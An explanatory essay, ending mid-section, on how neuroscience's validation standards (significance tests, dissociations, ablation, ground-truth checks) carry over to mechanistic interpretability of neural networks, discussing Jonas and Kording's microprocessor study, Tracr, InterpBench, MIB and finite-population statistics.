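# Neuroscience Validation Standards and Neural Networks: What Full Access and Cheap Intervention Change

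## Why brain research needed its standards and what changes with full access to a network

Much of neuroscience consists of claims about mechanism, such as that certain cells detect faces or that a particular region prepares a movement. A validation standard is a rule for deciding whether the evidence supports such a claim. Neuroscientists check whether chance could have produced a result, require stronger evidence when they run many tests at once, repeat experiments in new subjects, and compare what a patient can and cannot do after damage to one part of the brain. They developed these standards for an organ that they can record only in small, noisy samples and may alter only within ethical limits.

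Artificial neural networks are computer programs, loosely inspired by brain tissue, whose behaviour comes from numbers that a training procedure adjusts rather than from instructions that a programmer writes. Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how these networks behave by what happens inside them. They have full access to the network, so they can read every internal value, rerun the network exactly and change anything in it. They have borrowed heavily from neuroscience but disagree about whether the rules of evidence they borrowed still apply.

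### Inside a network

A network takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text turned into numbers, and passes it through layers of artificial neurons, called units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, the strengths of its connections, then adds up the products and passes on a result, called its activation. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same while the activations change with each input.

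A toy network scores film reviews using two inputs. One input is 1 if the review contains the word "good" and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for "not". Unit A subtracts the "not" input from the "good" input. Unit B adds the two inputs and subtracts 1. If a unit's total is negative, its activation is 0. The score is twice A's activation minus twice B's.

| Run | A | B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
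| "good" | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| "not good" | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| "not good", with B ablated to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good", with B patched in from "not good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines ablation as replacing a component's activations with reference values. Zero is the simplest choice, but an average or a value from another input is also common. Ablating B removes the negative verdict on "not good". Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another and measures the change in the output. Copying B's value from the run on "not good" into the run on "good" lowers the score from +2 to 0.

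A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. Among reviews that contain "good", a probe on B would perfectly identify which ones also contain "not", even if the score did not depend on B. A circuit is a subset of components and connections claimed to produce a particular behaviour. The patching run is evidence against calling B alone the toy network's negation circuit, because B alone moves the score only halfway from +2 to −2. The other half of the change runs through A, which the word "not" switches off.

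With two units, anyone can check this on paper. But AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep networks famous in 2012, has 60 million parameters, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions. Nobody wrote down what any of these parameters is for, so claims about circuits in real networks take more work. In one often-cited example from 2023, Wang and colleagues traced a set of components that GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, uses to pick out the indirect object of a clause.

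### What brain researchers have to work around

Neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons they want to understand. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2019), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, wrote that techniques could then record hundreds of neurons at once. Techniques have improved since, but the human primary visual cortex alone has roughly 150 million neurons, and experimenters have limited control over which ones the electrode records. Researchers therefore use statistical inference to generalize from the sample to the population. They ask how often a sample like theirs would show the pattern if the wider population lacked it, which guards against mistaking a quirk of forty cells for a property of a region.

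The neurons that experimenters do record are noisy. A neuron fires a different number of spikes when the same animal sees the same picture again. Experimenters therefore repeat each trial many times, average the results, and use a significance test to compare the difference between two conditions with the scatter within each. Averaging is slow because halving the noise in an average takes four times as many trials.

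Subjects are scarce too. Animals are expensive, and patients with the right injury are rare. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how small samples in early brain imaging made spurious associations worse. Replication helps address this because another group repeats the experiment on new subjects to find out whether the effect holds across the species or only in a few individuals. Brain scanners create the opposite problem of too many measurements per subject. At the usual threshold of 5 per cent, a scan with 10,000 independent measurement points and no real effect would still yield about 500 "significant" ones. Researchers therefore correct for multiple comparisons. The best-known illustration of why they need to is a 2009 scan of a dead salmon that appeared to respond to photographs of people.

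Intervening in a brain is also difficult. No ethics board will let a researcher destroy part of a healthy person's brain to see what happens, and even in animals it is hard to silence one chosen neuron. Optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically modified cells on or off, has made this easier, but it is still not routine. Much of the classic evidence therefore comes from strokes, wounds and surgery, where researchers can't choose the location of the damage. Neuroscientists work around this by looking for dissociations, in which damage impairs one ability but spares another. If damage to one region impairs reading but not speech, reading might simply be the more fragile skill. A second patient, with damage elsewhere, who can read but not speak makes that explanation much less likely.

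### Olah's list of advantages

In March 2021 Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, posted *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, a short note on why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. The note is rough and informal, and he says at the outset that he knows little about neuroscience, but it is still a convenient list of what full access to a network provides.

Olah begins with recording. An interpretability researcher can record every unit's response to as many stimuli as they want, commonly millions. There is no recording noise, no synapses tire, and researchers can return to the same unchanged units to measure something they missed. Neuroscientists have spent years on the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, but Olah points out that this map would still leave out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. For a neural network,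 all of that information is stored in a file. Researchers can also ablate a unit, force it to a chosen value or rewrite a single connection. Olah mentions that researchers have removed trees and windows from generated images by ablating units, and have blinded a game-playing agent to one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

Two of Olah's points have held up less well, or at least apply less widely. Convolutional image networks reuse the same weights at every position in the image, so early vision in the network InceptionV1 comes down to about 1,000 distinct units, few enough to study one by one. This is true of image networks of a certain period, but not of large language models. Olah also recommends feature visualisation, which starts from random noise and adjusts the input step by step until a chosen unit responds strongly. He argues that whatever appears in the finished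 image is there because it made the unit respond more, so a complete dog's head means the unit detects dogs' heads, and a lone eye means it detects something narrower. He adds a caveat about the extra constraints that keep such images legible, which deserves more weight than he gave it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which these methods produced compelling structure that was only weakly tied to the computation it was supposed to explain.

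The last advantage Olah lists is that everyone can study the same "brain". He and his collaborators all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars, and a colleague at another institution can examine that unit immediately. Two neuroscientists in different laboratories can't do this with a living neuron. But InceptionV1 is only one network. By studying it, researchers can establish whether a finding about InceptionV1 is correct, but not whether a second network trained the same way from a different random start would have a car detector at all.

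The advantages on this list eliminate two constraints that brain research faces, trial-to-trial noise and the need to sample neurons, along with most of the limits on intervention. A significance test that compares an effect with the variation between repeated trials cannot be used when every repeat returns the same number. Olah did not say which rules of evidence no longer apply. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a post from later that year, he called the link between the two fields deep because his team kept finding in networks what neuroscientists had already found in brains, but he also advised paying careful attention to the differences.

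He was still making the case to neuroscientists in 2026, in a keynote at Cosyne, the main computational neuroscience conference. According to one attendee's account, *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), he said that language models are easier to study than brains, and the audience received the talk rather badly. The attendee accepted the technical point but complained that people at a brain conference mostly want to understand brains.

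### Where full access runs out

A researcher who records every unit without noise still faces sampling error, because nobody can test every input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the word pieces in which language models process text, there are about 10^47 different ten-token prompts. In the toy network, someone who tested only reviews containing "good" would find that B is active exactly when "not" is present, and would call B a detector of "not". That conclusion would be wrong even though every measurement was exact, because B stays at zero on a review that contains "not" without "good".

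Access also depends on where one works. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) were Anthropic staff when they traced the internal mechanisms of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Outsiders cannot redo that study on the same model, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. The same is true in 2026 of most leading commercial models, which the public reaches through an app or a programming interface that returns text but no activations. Outside researchers instead study models with published weights, and must then argue that their findings apply to the models they cannot inspect.

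Having a complete record of a network's values is far from knowing what they mean. Barrett and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that researchers had the full connectivity and activity of deep networks and still could not say how or why the networks worked. They concluded that neuroscience needs better instruments for recording brains, but that these instruments will not be enough. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, reports a similar problem in brain research, where a decade of major advances in recording has not produced a theory linking neural computation to intelligent behaviour.

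Barrett and colleagues saw the shared difficulty as a reason to share methods, and their review covers those that already worked in both fields. Neuroscientists find a cell's preferred stimulus by showing it many stimuli, while network researchers synthesise the image that activates a unit most. Statistical techniques for comparing two populations of neurons can also compare two layers, two networks, or a network and a brain, since they need only recordings. The most instructive case was ablation, or deleting units. In 2018, Morcos, Barrett and two co-workers measured how selective each unit in a network was for a class of images, deleted it, and measured how far accuracy fell. They found little relation between a unit's selectivity and the loss of accuracy. A follow-up by other researchers, which looked at the worst-hit class rather than overall accuracy, found a significant but weak correlation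 of about 0.22. Such an experiment would be hard to run in a brain, but it bears directly on neuroscientists' long-standing focus on cells with clear tuning, which arose partly from what electrodes could pick up.

The same review acknowledges that many network methods rely on information that cannot be obtained from a brain, such as the complete training history, and that brains learn and signal differently from networks. The proposal concerned tools for analysis, and it mostly did not address what should count as sufficient evidence once the tools have produced a result. Researchers have since disagreed about this question.

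### Three positions on the old standards

Some researchers think the standards are still necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this case most fully, arguing that an explanation of a network is always an inference from a finite set of runs under particular assumptions. Like any statistical inference, it therefore needs a measure of uncertainty and a comparison with a system that lacks the mechanism. The paper also addresses the objection that interpretability needs better methods rather than more statistics. It argues that many of the better methods, such as random baselines, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one case at a time.

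Hu and colleagues defend applying neuroscience's standards of inference to neural networks. Neuroscientists learned to distinguish information that is present in a brain area from information that the brain uses, and knowing that a part matters from knowing what it does. Research on networks needs both distinctions again. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region stops the singing at once, but birds recover from the deficit caused by permanently destroying it. The sudden intervention had disturbed other circuits downstream. When researchers ablate an attention head in a language model (a component that moves information between positions in the text), later components can partly make up for the loss within the same run. In both cases, the size of the effect doesn't reveal the part's function. Perfect recording would not have solved this problem, so this argument for the standards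 holds up better under full access than any argument based on noise.

Olah and his Anthropic colleague Adam Jermyn hold a rival view, that the standards guard against the wrong errors. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, they describe researchers who define a metric, declare that it represents some property of interest, and measure it carefully, with error bars, when the main weakness is whether the metric tracks the property at all. They call this cargo-cult science, Richard Feynman's term for work that has the outward forms of rigour without the substance. In their own work, summary statistics made one change to their method for extracting features look promising, but they saw that the statistics were misleading when they inspected the features by eye. In a young field, they would rather trust structure too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, such as the cells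 Robert Hooke saw under his microscope.

That remedy is weaker than the diagnosis because it relies on someone's judgment that a pattern could not be an artefact. Olah and Jermyn concede that it is exceedingly easy to fool oneself this way. Researchers have also found features that look interpretable in networks with random weights.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, accept a similar diagnosis but prescribe something more formal. By their slogan, "Validation is not identification," they mean that a good score shows that an explanation is consistent with the network, but whether it singles out the cause depends on assumptions that authors seldom state. Activation patching, for example, assumes that the inserted value does not activate a dormant parallel pathway. Of ten papers that Lin and Liu examined, none had a section on such assumptions, and five offered a validation score as causal support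 without distinguishing validation from identification. They picked the ten by hand, and their larger check of thirty papers relied on titles and abstracts, which were unlikely to reveal a section on assumptions. The audit shows that the habit exists in prominent work but provides little evidence of how common it is. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *Position*, likewise list causal interpretations that go beyond the evidence among the field's recurring pitfalls.

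The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes errors of estimation, which ordinary statistics addresses, from cases where researchers measured something other than what they claim and cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. It treats the last as the deeper problem, and more precision cannot fix it. The camps still disagree about how much estimation error remains in a system without recording noise. Some must remain, given the 10^47 prompts and the variation between networks from different random starts.

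The harshest criticism of the standards is that they are too weak, for brains as well as for networks. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on a neuroscience news site, points to localisation illusions, in which an intervention changes behaviour exactly as expected but leads researchers to attribute the function to the wrong part of the network. Researchers have also produced such a specific change by editing weights outside the part identified by the localisation test. A neuroscientist who saw such a change in an animal would normally publish it as a success. The essay adds that the number of interventions needed for a complete account can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, though that is the worst case and may not be typical. It also says that neuroscience's tools have failed on even modestly complex circuitry, alluding to an experiment on a microprocessor.

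Grace Lindsay's *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues more cautiously towards the same end. She argues that the common analysis tools shape the whole field, though there is little empirical evidence that they find what they are supposed to find. She does not claim that the tools fail, and proposes to get that evidence by testing them on artificial networks, where a researcher can check the answer.

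## Checking a method on a system whose workings are known

Researchers can check a method of analysis by applying it to a system whose mechanism they already know, without using that knowledge, and comparing the result with the truth. A laboratory checks a new thermometer in a similar way, by putting it in melting ice, where it should read 0 °C. After enough trials, researchers know how often the method misses a part that matters and how often it picks out one that does not.

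Neuroscientists can rarely check a method this way, because for most of the brain they have no independent account of the mechanism to compare its results with. This is a serious gap because replication and significance tests protect against flukes, but a method that goes wrong in the same way every time will pass both.

The best-known forerunner of such a test is a work of satire, and nobody ran the experiment it describes. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) recalled a mathematics teacher's advice to try an approach on a problem that already has a solution. Lazebnik, a cell biologist, imagined his colleagues trying to fix an old transistor radio with about a hundred parts. They sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time. One laboratory finds a wire without which the music stops, follows it to a long metal rod, and names the rod the Most Important Component.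 A rival laboratory finds that some radios need a graphite part instead. The two argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two parts the radio needs. Every observation is correct, but the radio probably stays broken, because parts that are out of tune look the same as parts that are in tune. Lazebnik blamed the vague diagrams that biologists draw, and wanted them to adopt a quantitative language like that of engineers.

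### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Fifteen years later, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a real version. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64 and, in nearly identical form, in Atari's games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced its wiring and written a simulator that gives the voltage on every wire and the state of all 3,510 transistors, which are tiny switches. The simulation has no noise, and an experimenter can change anything in it. Researchers have the same kind of access to an artificial neural network.

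Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit operate on numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience's standard analyses would lead anyone towards this description.

Jonas and Kording used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, in place of an animal's behaviours. The simulator was too slow for real play and had no joystick input, so each "behaviour" was ten seconds of a game starting up.

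They first disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it permanently on, and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Of the transistors, 1,565 made no difference when disabled, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.) On the usual reading of such results, each of the 186 is specific to one game, and one that stopped only Donkey Kong would be a "Donkey Kong transistor".

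No transistor is specific to one game. The transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, and a game needs a given transistor only if its code uses that operation. Suppose one transistor helps an adder carry a 1 from one binary digit to the next. Without that transistor, only games whose start-up code never produces that carry will boot. This difference between games is real and perfectly repeatable. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the results form a double dissociation, the pattern neuroscientists look for in two patients who have each lost an ability the other kept.

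The recordings were equally misleading. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a neuron's spike, and plotted each transistor's rate against the brightness of the pixel the console had just drawn. A few transistors showed strong tuning to brightness, but none of the five they display is directly involved in setting it. The tuning probably reflects differences between stages of the game. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found this combination in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact, but on the chip it arises from very simple interactions. Activity averaged over regions of the chip also had brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the computation.

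Two analyses of connectivity did somewhat better. An algorithm that sorted transistors by their wiring separated those that store a state from those that mostly invert a signal, although the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The other analysis, Granger causality, tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's activity. It correctly indicated that the instruction decoder influences the chip's status bits, and that the registers influence the accumulator, where results collect. But it also wrongly indicated communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

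Finally, Jonas and Kording compressed the activity of all the transistors into six time courses. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they had a list of 25 known signals to compare with. They also chose six time courses because that number gave the most interpretable picture.

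The analyses produced a mixture of truths, half-truths and errors, and someone without the wiring diagram would have had no way to tell which were which.

### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording had a complete record, a complete wiring diagram and the effect of removing every part, so their results can't be blamed on a shortage of data, as neuroscientists often blame their slow progress. The mistake in the Donkey Kong result was to conclude that a transistor is for the game because the game needs it. Stricter statistics would not have helped much, since the result does not come from noise or a small sample. The experiment therefore supports the view that the old standards are too weak, because a finding can meet them and still explain almost nothing about how the system works.

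Some readers have drawn more from Jonas and Kording's study than it supports. *A dynamical perspective*, a review of research on gene activity in single cells, summarises the study's lesson as the need for new approaches. Jonas and Kording did argue for better methods, but they tested only familiar ones, each applied in what they called a naïve way. They did not show that newer methods would succeed, or that the old ones would fail in better-designed experiments.

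An obvious objection is that a processor is not a brain. Jonas and Kording list many of the differences themselves: neurons are noisy, work in parallel and have far more inputs than a transistor, and evolution produces different designs from a small team of engineers. They reply that most of these differences ought to make the chip easier to understand. That is fair for noise and size, but one difference makes the chip harder to understand. Engineers built the 6502 to run any program, so everything particular to Donkey Kong is in the game's code rather than in the transistors. Training a neural network on a task changes the weights themselves, so looking for a unit that serves one task is more reasonable in a network than on the chip. The objection is much weaker against the tuning result, because a part of any complicated system can vary with a quantity that it does nothing to compute.

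Three games starting up are also a poor sample of what a processor does. Testing more games could only shorten the list of transistors that Donkey Kong alone needs, so the list depends as much on the choice of games as on the chip. Jonas and Kording accept this, and write that they would have learned far more from removing transistors if they could have controlled the code, for instance by making the chip repeat one arithmetic operation. They add that neuroscientists have the same problem, because hardly any behaviour engages just one process in a brain. Researchers who study artificial networks can write thousands of inputs that differ in a single respect, so the chip experiment probably understates what they can learn by removing parts.

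Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, pointed to a different problem. Neuroscientists have no formal definition of the understanding they seek, so the paper proposes one. Under this definition, anyone who claims to have reverse-engineered a circuit should be able to name a minimal set of changes that would give it some other desired behaviour. They should also be able to work this out with limited memory, which rules out storing a simulation of the whole system. By this measure the chip experiment partly succeeded, because it identified single transistors whose loss stops one game and spares the other two, but it would not help someone make the chip subtract where it now adds. Gurushankar and Grover prove that no general procedure can satisfy the definition for every system, though they also give simple systems for which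 someone can satisfy it.

### Trained networks as the test system

In *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023), Lindsay and Bau renew Lindsay's proposal from a year earlier to test neuroscience's analysis tools on artificial networks. Lindsay prefers networks to the microprocessor because their units, like neurons, add up weighted inputs from many others and because the network learns its task. The network only has to satisfy the assumptions of the tool under test, even if it works differently from the brain. Networks don't meet this condition for some tools, such as those that study noise shared between neurons, because a researcher would have to add the noise by hand and the result would depend on how they added it.

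Lindsay counts it as an advantage that nobody knows how a trained network works either, though this may seem a drawback in a test system. An analyst who knows the answer may steer towards it without noticing, and the choice of six time courses for the chip shows how much freedom the analyst has to do so. Test systems with known answers also tend to be tidy, so they favour tools that find tidy mechanisms.

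Lindsay proposes judging a tool by the experiments it leads to, rather than against a known answer. A tool gets the lowest of four grades if it gives nothing interpretable, the second if its results offer some intuition but suggest no experiment, and the third if they do suggest one. It gets the top grade if someone runs the experiment and the prediction holds. Her hypothetical example is a network that reads handwritten digits despite added visual noise. If an analysis separates the activity patterns that carry the digit from those that carry the type of noise, deleting the noise patterns should make the network more accurate, and a researcher can test this the same afternoon. She also wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and report every outcome, because otherwise the failures will go unpublished.

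The procedure is sensible, but it cannot fully replace checking against a known answer. A tool that credited the wrong part of the network because of a localisation illusion would still receive the top grade.

### Networks with planted answers

Another way to get a known answer is to build a network that carries out a chosen program. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The programmer writes in RASP, a language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations that change the value at each text position separately into layers of ordinary units, and operations that average values from selected positions into attention heads. It works out which values each variable can take, builds a block for each operation, and arranges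 the blocks in layers so that each comes after those it depends on. It also gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to.

One of their example programs computes, at each position, what share of the letters so far are "x".

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Share so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

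In the compiled network, one layer of units computes the middle row, and one attention head then averages it to get the bottom row. Each of these rows has its own dimension of the residual stream, and the other twelve dimensions hold the input. The compiler also adds an attention layer at the start and a layer of units at the end, only because the two kinds of layer must alternate. Neither added layer does anything, so a method that gives the opening attention layer part of the credit is therefore wrong.

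Lindner and colleagues offered their compiler as a tool for later tests and did not rank any methods with it. They also recognised that its networks are unnaturally neat. Trained networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, a condition called superposition. To imitate this, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression step that mapped the compiled variables into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped features the task did not need and let less important features overlap.

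*InterpBench* (2024) provides a more realistic test with 86 small transformers that acquired their circuits through training. Most of the circuits come from Tracr programs. The training uses interchange interventions, a form of activation patching that replaces the activation meant to represent a variable, and continues until the output changes as it would in the program. The ordinary version of this training failed to plant the circuits correctly because parts outside the intended circuit could still influence the output. A stricter version, which also trains those parts to have no effect, succeeded. Using such models to check a method therefore requires evidence that training planted the intended circuits.

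When the true circuit is known, researchers can count the real connections a method finds and the false ones it adds. The benchmark compared several methods of circuit discovery. ACDC patches each connection in turn and discards those that hardly affect the output. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask that switches off as many parts as it can while preserving the behaviour. ACDC was substantially better than Subnetwork Probing at identifying the true circuits. Its performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a version of Edge Attribution Patching, which estimates the effect of patching every connection from how sensitive the output is to small changes. This is useful in practice because estimating the effects takes far less computing than testing connections one at a time.

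### From planted circuits to ordinary models

*InterpBench* calls its evaluation a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method which fails on these small networks will not give faithful results on a large language model. "Best case" would be a more natural name, because the networks are tiny and each contains a single circuit, whereas a language model runs many tasks through the same parts. Failing on these networks therefore counts against a method, but succeeding is only weak evidence that it will work on a language model.

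A method that scores well on a small network can do badly on a larger one because of size alone. If it wrongly includes 1 per cent of the connections that play no part in a task, it adds about two false connections in a network of 200 but about 300 in a network of 30,000, which could easily outnumber the real circuit. Planted circuits also lack much of what makes trained models difficult, such as later components that partly compensate when a researcher ablates a single part. And because somebody has to write each program first, the tests cover only mechanisms that people can already express. A trained network might instead combine dozens of rough rules of thumb, and a method's record on neat algorithms would be a poor guide to how well it works on those.

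Training the circuits into the models may also affect the results. The training made patching the intended parts have the right effect and patching everything else have none. This gives some advantage to methods that search for circuits by patching, as ACDC does. These methods could do worse in an ordinary model, whose parts haven't been trained to respond cleanly.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) addressed the realism problem with a benchmark of four tasks and five models, most of them ordinary language models. One track compares methods for finding circuits. The other compares methods for locating a causal variable, meaning an intermediate quantity that the model would compute if it solved the task in a particular way. Nobody knows the true workings of the ordinary models, so the circuit track scores methods by faithfulness, or how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's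 behaviour. Faithfulness is measured at several circuit sizes, and the score is the area under the resulting curve, so a method scores well if even its small circuits reproduce most of the network's behaviour.

On this track, Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that optimise a mask did best. In *InterpBench*, however, Subnetwork Probing, which also trains a mask, did clearly worse than ACDC. The two benchmarks did not test identical methods, and mask methods may have improved in the intervening year. It is also possible that masks scored well without finding the connections the model uses, because a mask trained to preserve the model's behaviour is trained on something very close to faithfulness.

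For causal variables, a method has to identify where in the activations the variable lies. The scorers then change it there and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses interventions on labelled examples to learn which directions in the activations act like the variable. Sparse autoencoders, second networks that re-express activations as a few active features out of many, did no better than the model's raw neurons. Distributed alignment search had an advantage over autoencoders, which learn their features without information about which variable will be tested. The comparison with raw neurons is fairer and counts more against autoencoders, because people train them mainly to find units more meaningful than neurons.

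Later entries have raised the scores. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a public competition built on MIB, entrants improved circuit finding most by combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. For causal variables, they made substantial gains by replacing linear methods with non-linear ones, some of which were small neural networks. These gains are hard to interpret. A more flexible method may find variables that a linear one cannot, but it can also more easily construct something that passes the intervention test whether or not the model uses it. Running the same entries on networks with planted variables would help to separate these two explanations, because the variables' true locations are known.

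## Significance tests when every unit can be measured

A significance test found no statistically significant difference between two of InterpBench's circuit-finding methods. Such tests guard against mistaking chance for a real effect. In brain studies, chance enters through noisy cells and small samples. A researcher who can record every unit of a network without noise has to work out where chance still enters, if at all.

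### How the test works

Suppose a neuroscientist wants to know whether a neuron responds differently to faces and houses. They show four pictures of each in random order and count the spikes. The faces produce 11, 12, 14 and 15 spikes, and the houses 6, 7, 9 and 10.

The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually the claim that there is no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that the kind of picture does not affect the neuron's response. The neuroscientist then picks a test statistic, a single number that should be far from zero if the null is false. One suitable choice is the difference between the two averages, which is 13 − 8 = 5 spikes.

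Next they work out how large this difference would tend to be if the null were true. The eight counts would then be the same whichever pictures were labeled "face", so they can assign the four "face" labels in all 70 possible ways and calculate the difference each time. Only two of the 70 arrangements give a difference as far from zero as 5, the real one and the one with every label swapped. The p-value is that share, 2/70, or about 0.03. This is below the customary threshold of 0.05, so the neuroscientist rejects the null. As Trott explains in *Who's afraid of the null hypothesis?*, other tests assume a distribution of chance differences instead of building one by shuffling labels, but the reasoning is the same.

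A p-value is easy to misread. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, point out that reading one correctly requires imagining many repeats of an experiment that was run only once. A p-value of 0.03 means that if the null hypothesis were true, about 3 repeats in 100 would give a difference at least as large as the one observed. This does not make the probability of the null 3 per cent, because that probability also depends on how plausible the null was beforehand.

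The p-value is therefore meaningful only if something would vary between repeats. For the neuron, both the spike counts and the choice of pictures would vary. A network always responds the same way to a given picture, so any variation must come from what the researcher sampled. That could be the units, the inputs, or the network itself, which is one of many that the same training recipe could have produced.

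### A complete count of units

When researchers measure only some members of a population, the standard error describes how far the sample's average typically falls from the population's. Textbooks usually give it as s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the measured values and n is how many there are. That version treats the population as endless. For a population of N members the formula is

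standard error = (s/√n) · √((N − n)/(N − 1))

In *Finite Populations, and Choosing a Sample Size*, Vrbik gives three conditions for using the finite population correction: the population size N is fixed, no member is measured twice, and the sample is at least about 5 per cent of the population. Suppose a layer has 3,000 units whose average activations on a fixed set of images have a standard deviation of 1.

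| Units measured | s/√n | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.183 | 0.182 |
| 300 | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| 1,500 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| 3,000 | 0.018 | 0 |

In the last row, N − n is zero, so the standard error is zero whatever the value of s. There is only one way to choose 3,000 units out of 3,000, so another "sample" would return the same average.

Neuroscientists have little use for the finite population correction. For a sample of 200 of the 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex, it changes the standard error by less than one part in a million. *Sampling Fraction*, a University of Michigan teaching page on survey sampling, advises leaving the correction out because the uncorrected figure is easier to calculate and conservative. This is bad advice for a complete recording of a network, where omitting the correction gives a standard error of 0.018 for an average that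 the researcher knows exactly.

Economists have the same problem when they have data on all 50 American states. In *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) write that if researchers observe every state and ask only how the average outcome differs between two groups of states, the standard error should be zero. A statement such as "on these 1,000 images, 12 per cent of the units in this layer respond at least twice as strongly to dogs as to cats" needs no p-value either.

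Most people also want to know which units prefer dogs in general. In *Estimation uncertainty in repeated finite populations*, Sancibrián (2024) studies cases where researchers count a whole population but cannot directly observe the feature they care about, so some uncertainty remains. A unit's general preference for dogs is such a feature, because a researcher can only estimate it from some set of pictures.

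Measuring more units does not reduce this uncertainty, because all the units are tested on the same pictures. If most of the dogs in the set are standing on grass, every unit that responds to green will appear selective for dogs. A test that treats 3,000 units as 3,000 independent observations could produce a very small p-value for an effect that is due only to the choice of pictures.

### One set of numbers, three claims

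Suppose a researcher gives a language model all 400 sums of two numbers from 0 to 19, in a fixed wording, and runs each sum once with one attention head intact and once with it ablated. Ablating the head lowers the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across the sums.

The figure of 0.06 is exact for the 400 sums, even though it is a causal effect. Abadie and colleagues stress that a complete count normally isn't enough to answer a causal question. A state either has a higher minimum wage or does not, so half of the outcomes needed for the comparison are missing even when the data cover all 50 states. They were writing about economics, but neuroscientists have the same problem because they cannot both silence a cell and leave it alone on the same trial. Researchers can run a network on the same input with and without an intervention, so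 they can measure both outcomes.

If the 400 prompts were instead a random sample of the arithmetic questions that users ask, the fall of 0.06 would be an estimate with a standard error of 0.30/√400 = 0.015. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.03 to 0.09. The estimate is four standard errors from zero, so a test would reject the hypothesis of no effect.

| Claim about ablating the head | What could vary | Sample size |
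|---|---|---|
| It costs 0.06 on these 400 prompts | Nothing | Complete count |
| It costs about 0.06 on users' questions | Prompts | 400 |
| It costs about 0.06 in any network trained this way | Networks | 1 |

The complete list of small sums would not support the claim about users' questions, even with an interval, because it contains no three-digit sums, which the model may handle differently. Gelman (2023), in *What is a standard error?*, makes a similar point about the 50 states. Someone who uses this year's figures for every state to understand another year has data from only one year, which cannot show how much years differ. He argues that researchers nearly always want to generalise, and that the right standard error depends on the generalisation they want to make. Likewise, a list of sums in one fixed wording cannot show how much results differ between wordings.

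The sample size in the last row of the table is 1, and one network is not enough to calculate a standard error. Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* treats networks trained from different random starting points as a population. It surveys ten highly cited computer vision papers from 2016 to 2020, none of which gave a measure of uncertainty or a significance test for its results. Trosten assessed only the papers themselves, and they proposed new methods rather than explanations of networks. But anyone who studies one network and draws conclusions about "transformers" is also generalizing from a sample of one, and testing that network on more inputs does not make the sample of networks larger.

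*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds interventions to the list of things researchers sample, since nobody tries every possible ablation and patch.

### A million inputs

When a researcher treats the inputs as the sample, full access makes it easy to collect millions of them. Samples this large cause a problem that neuroscientists seldom face.

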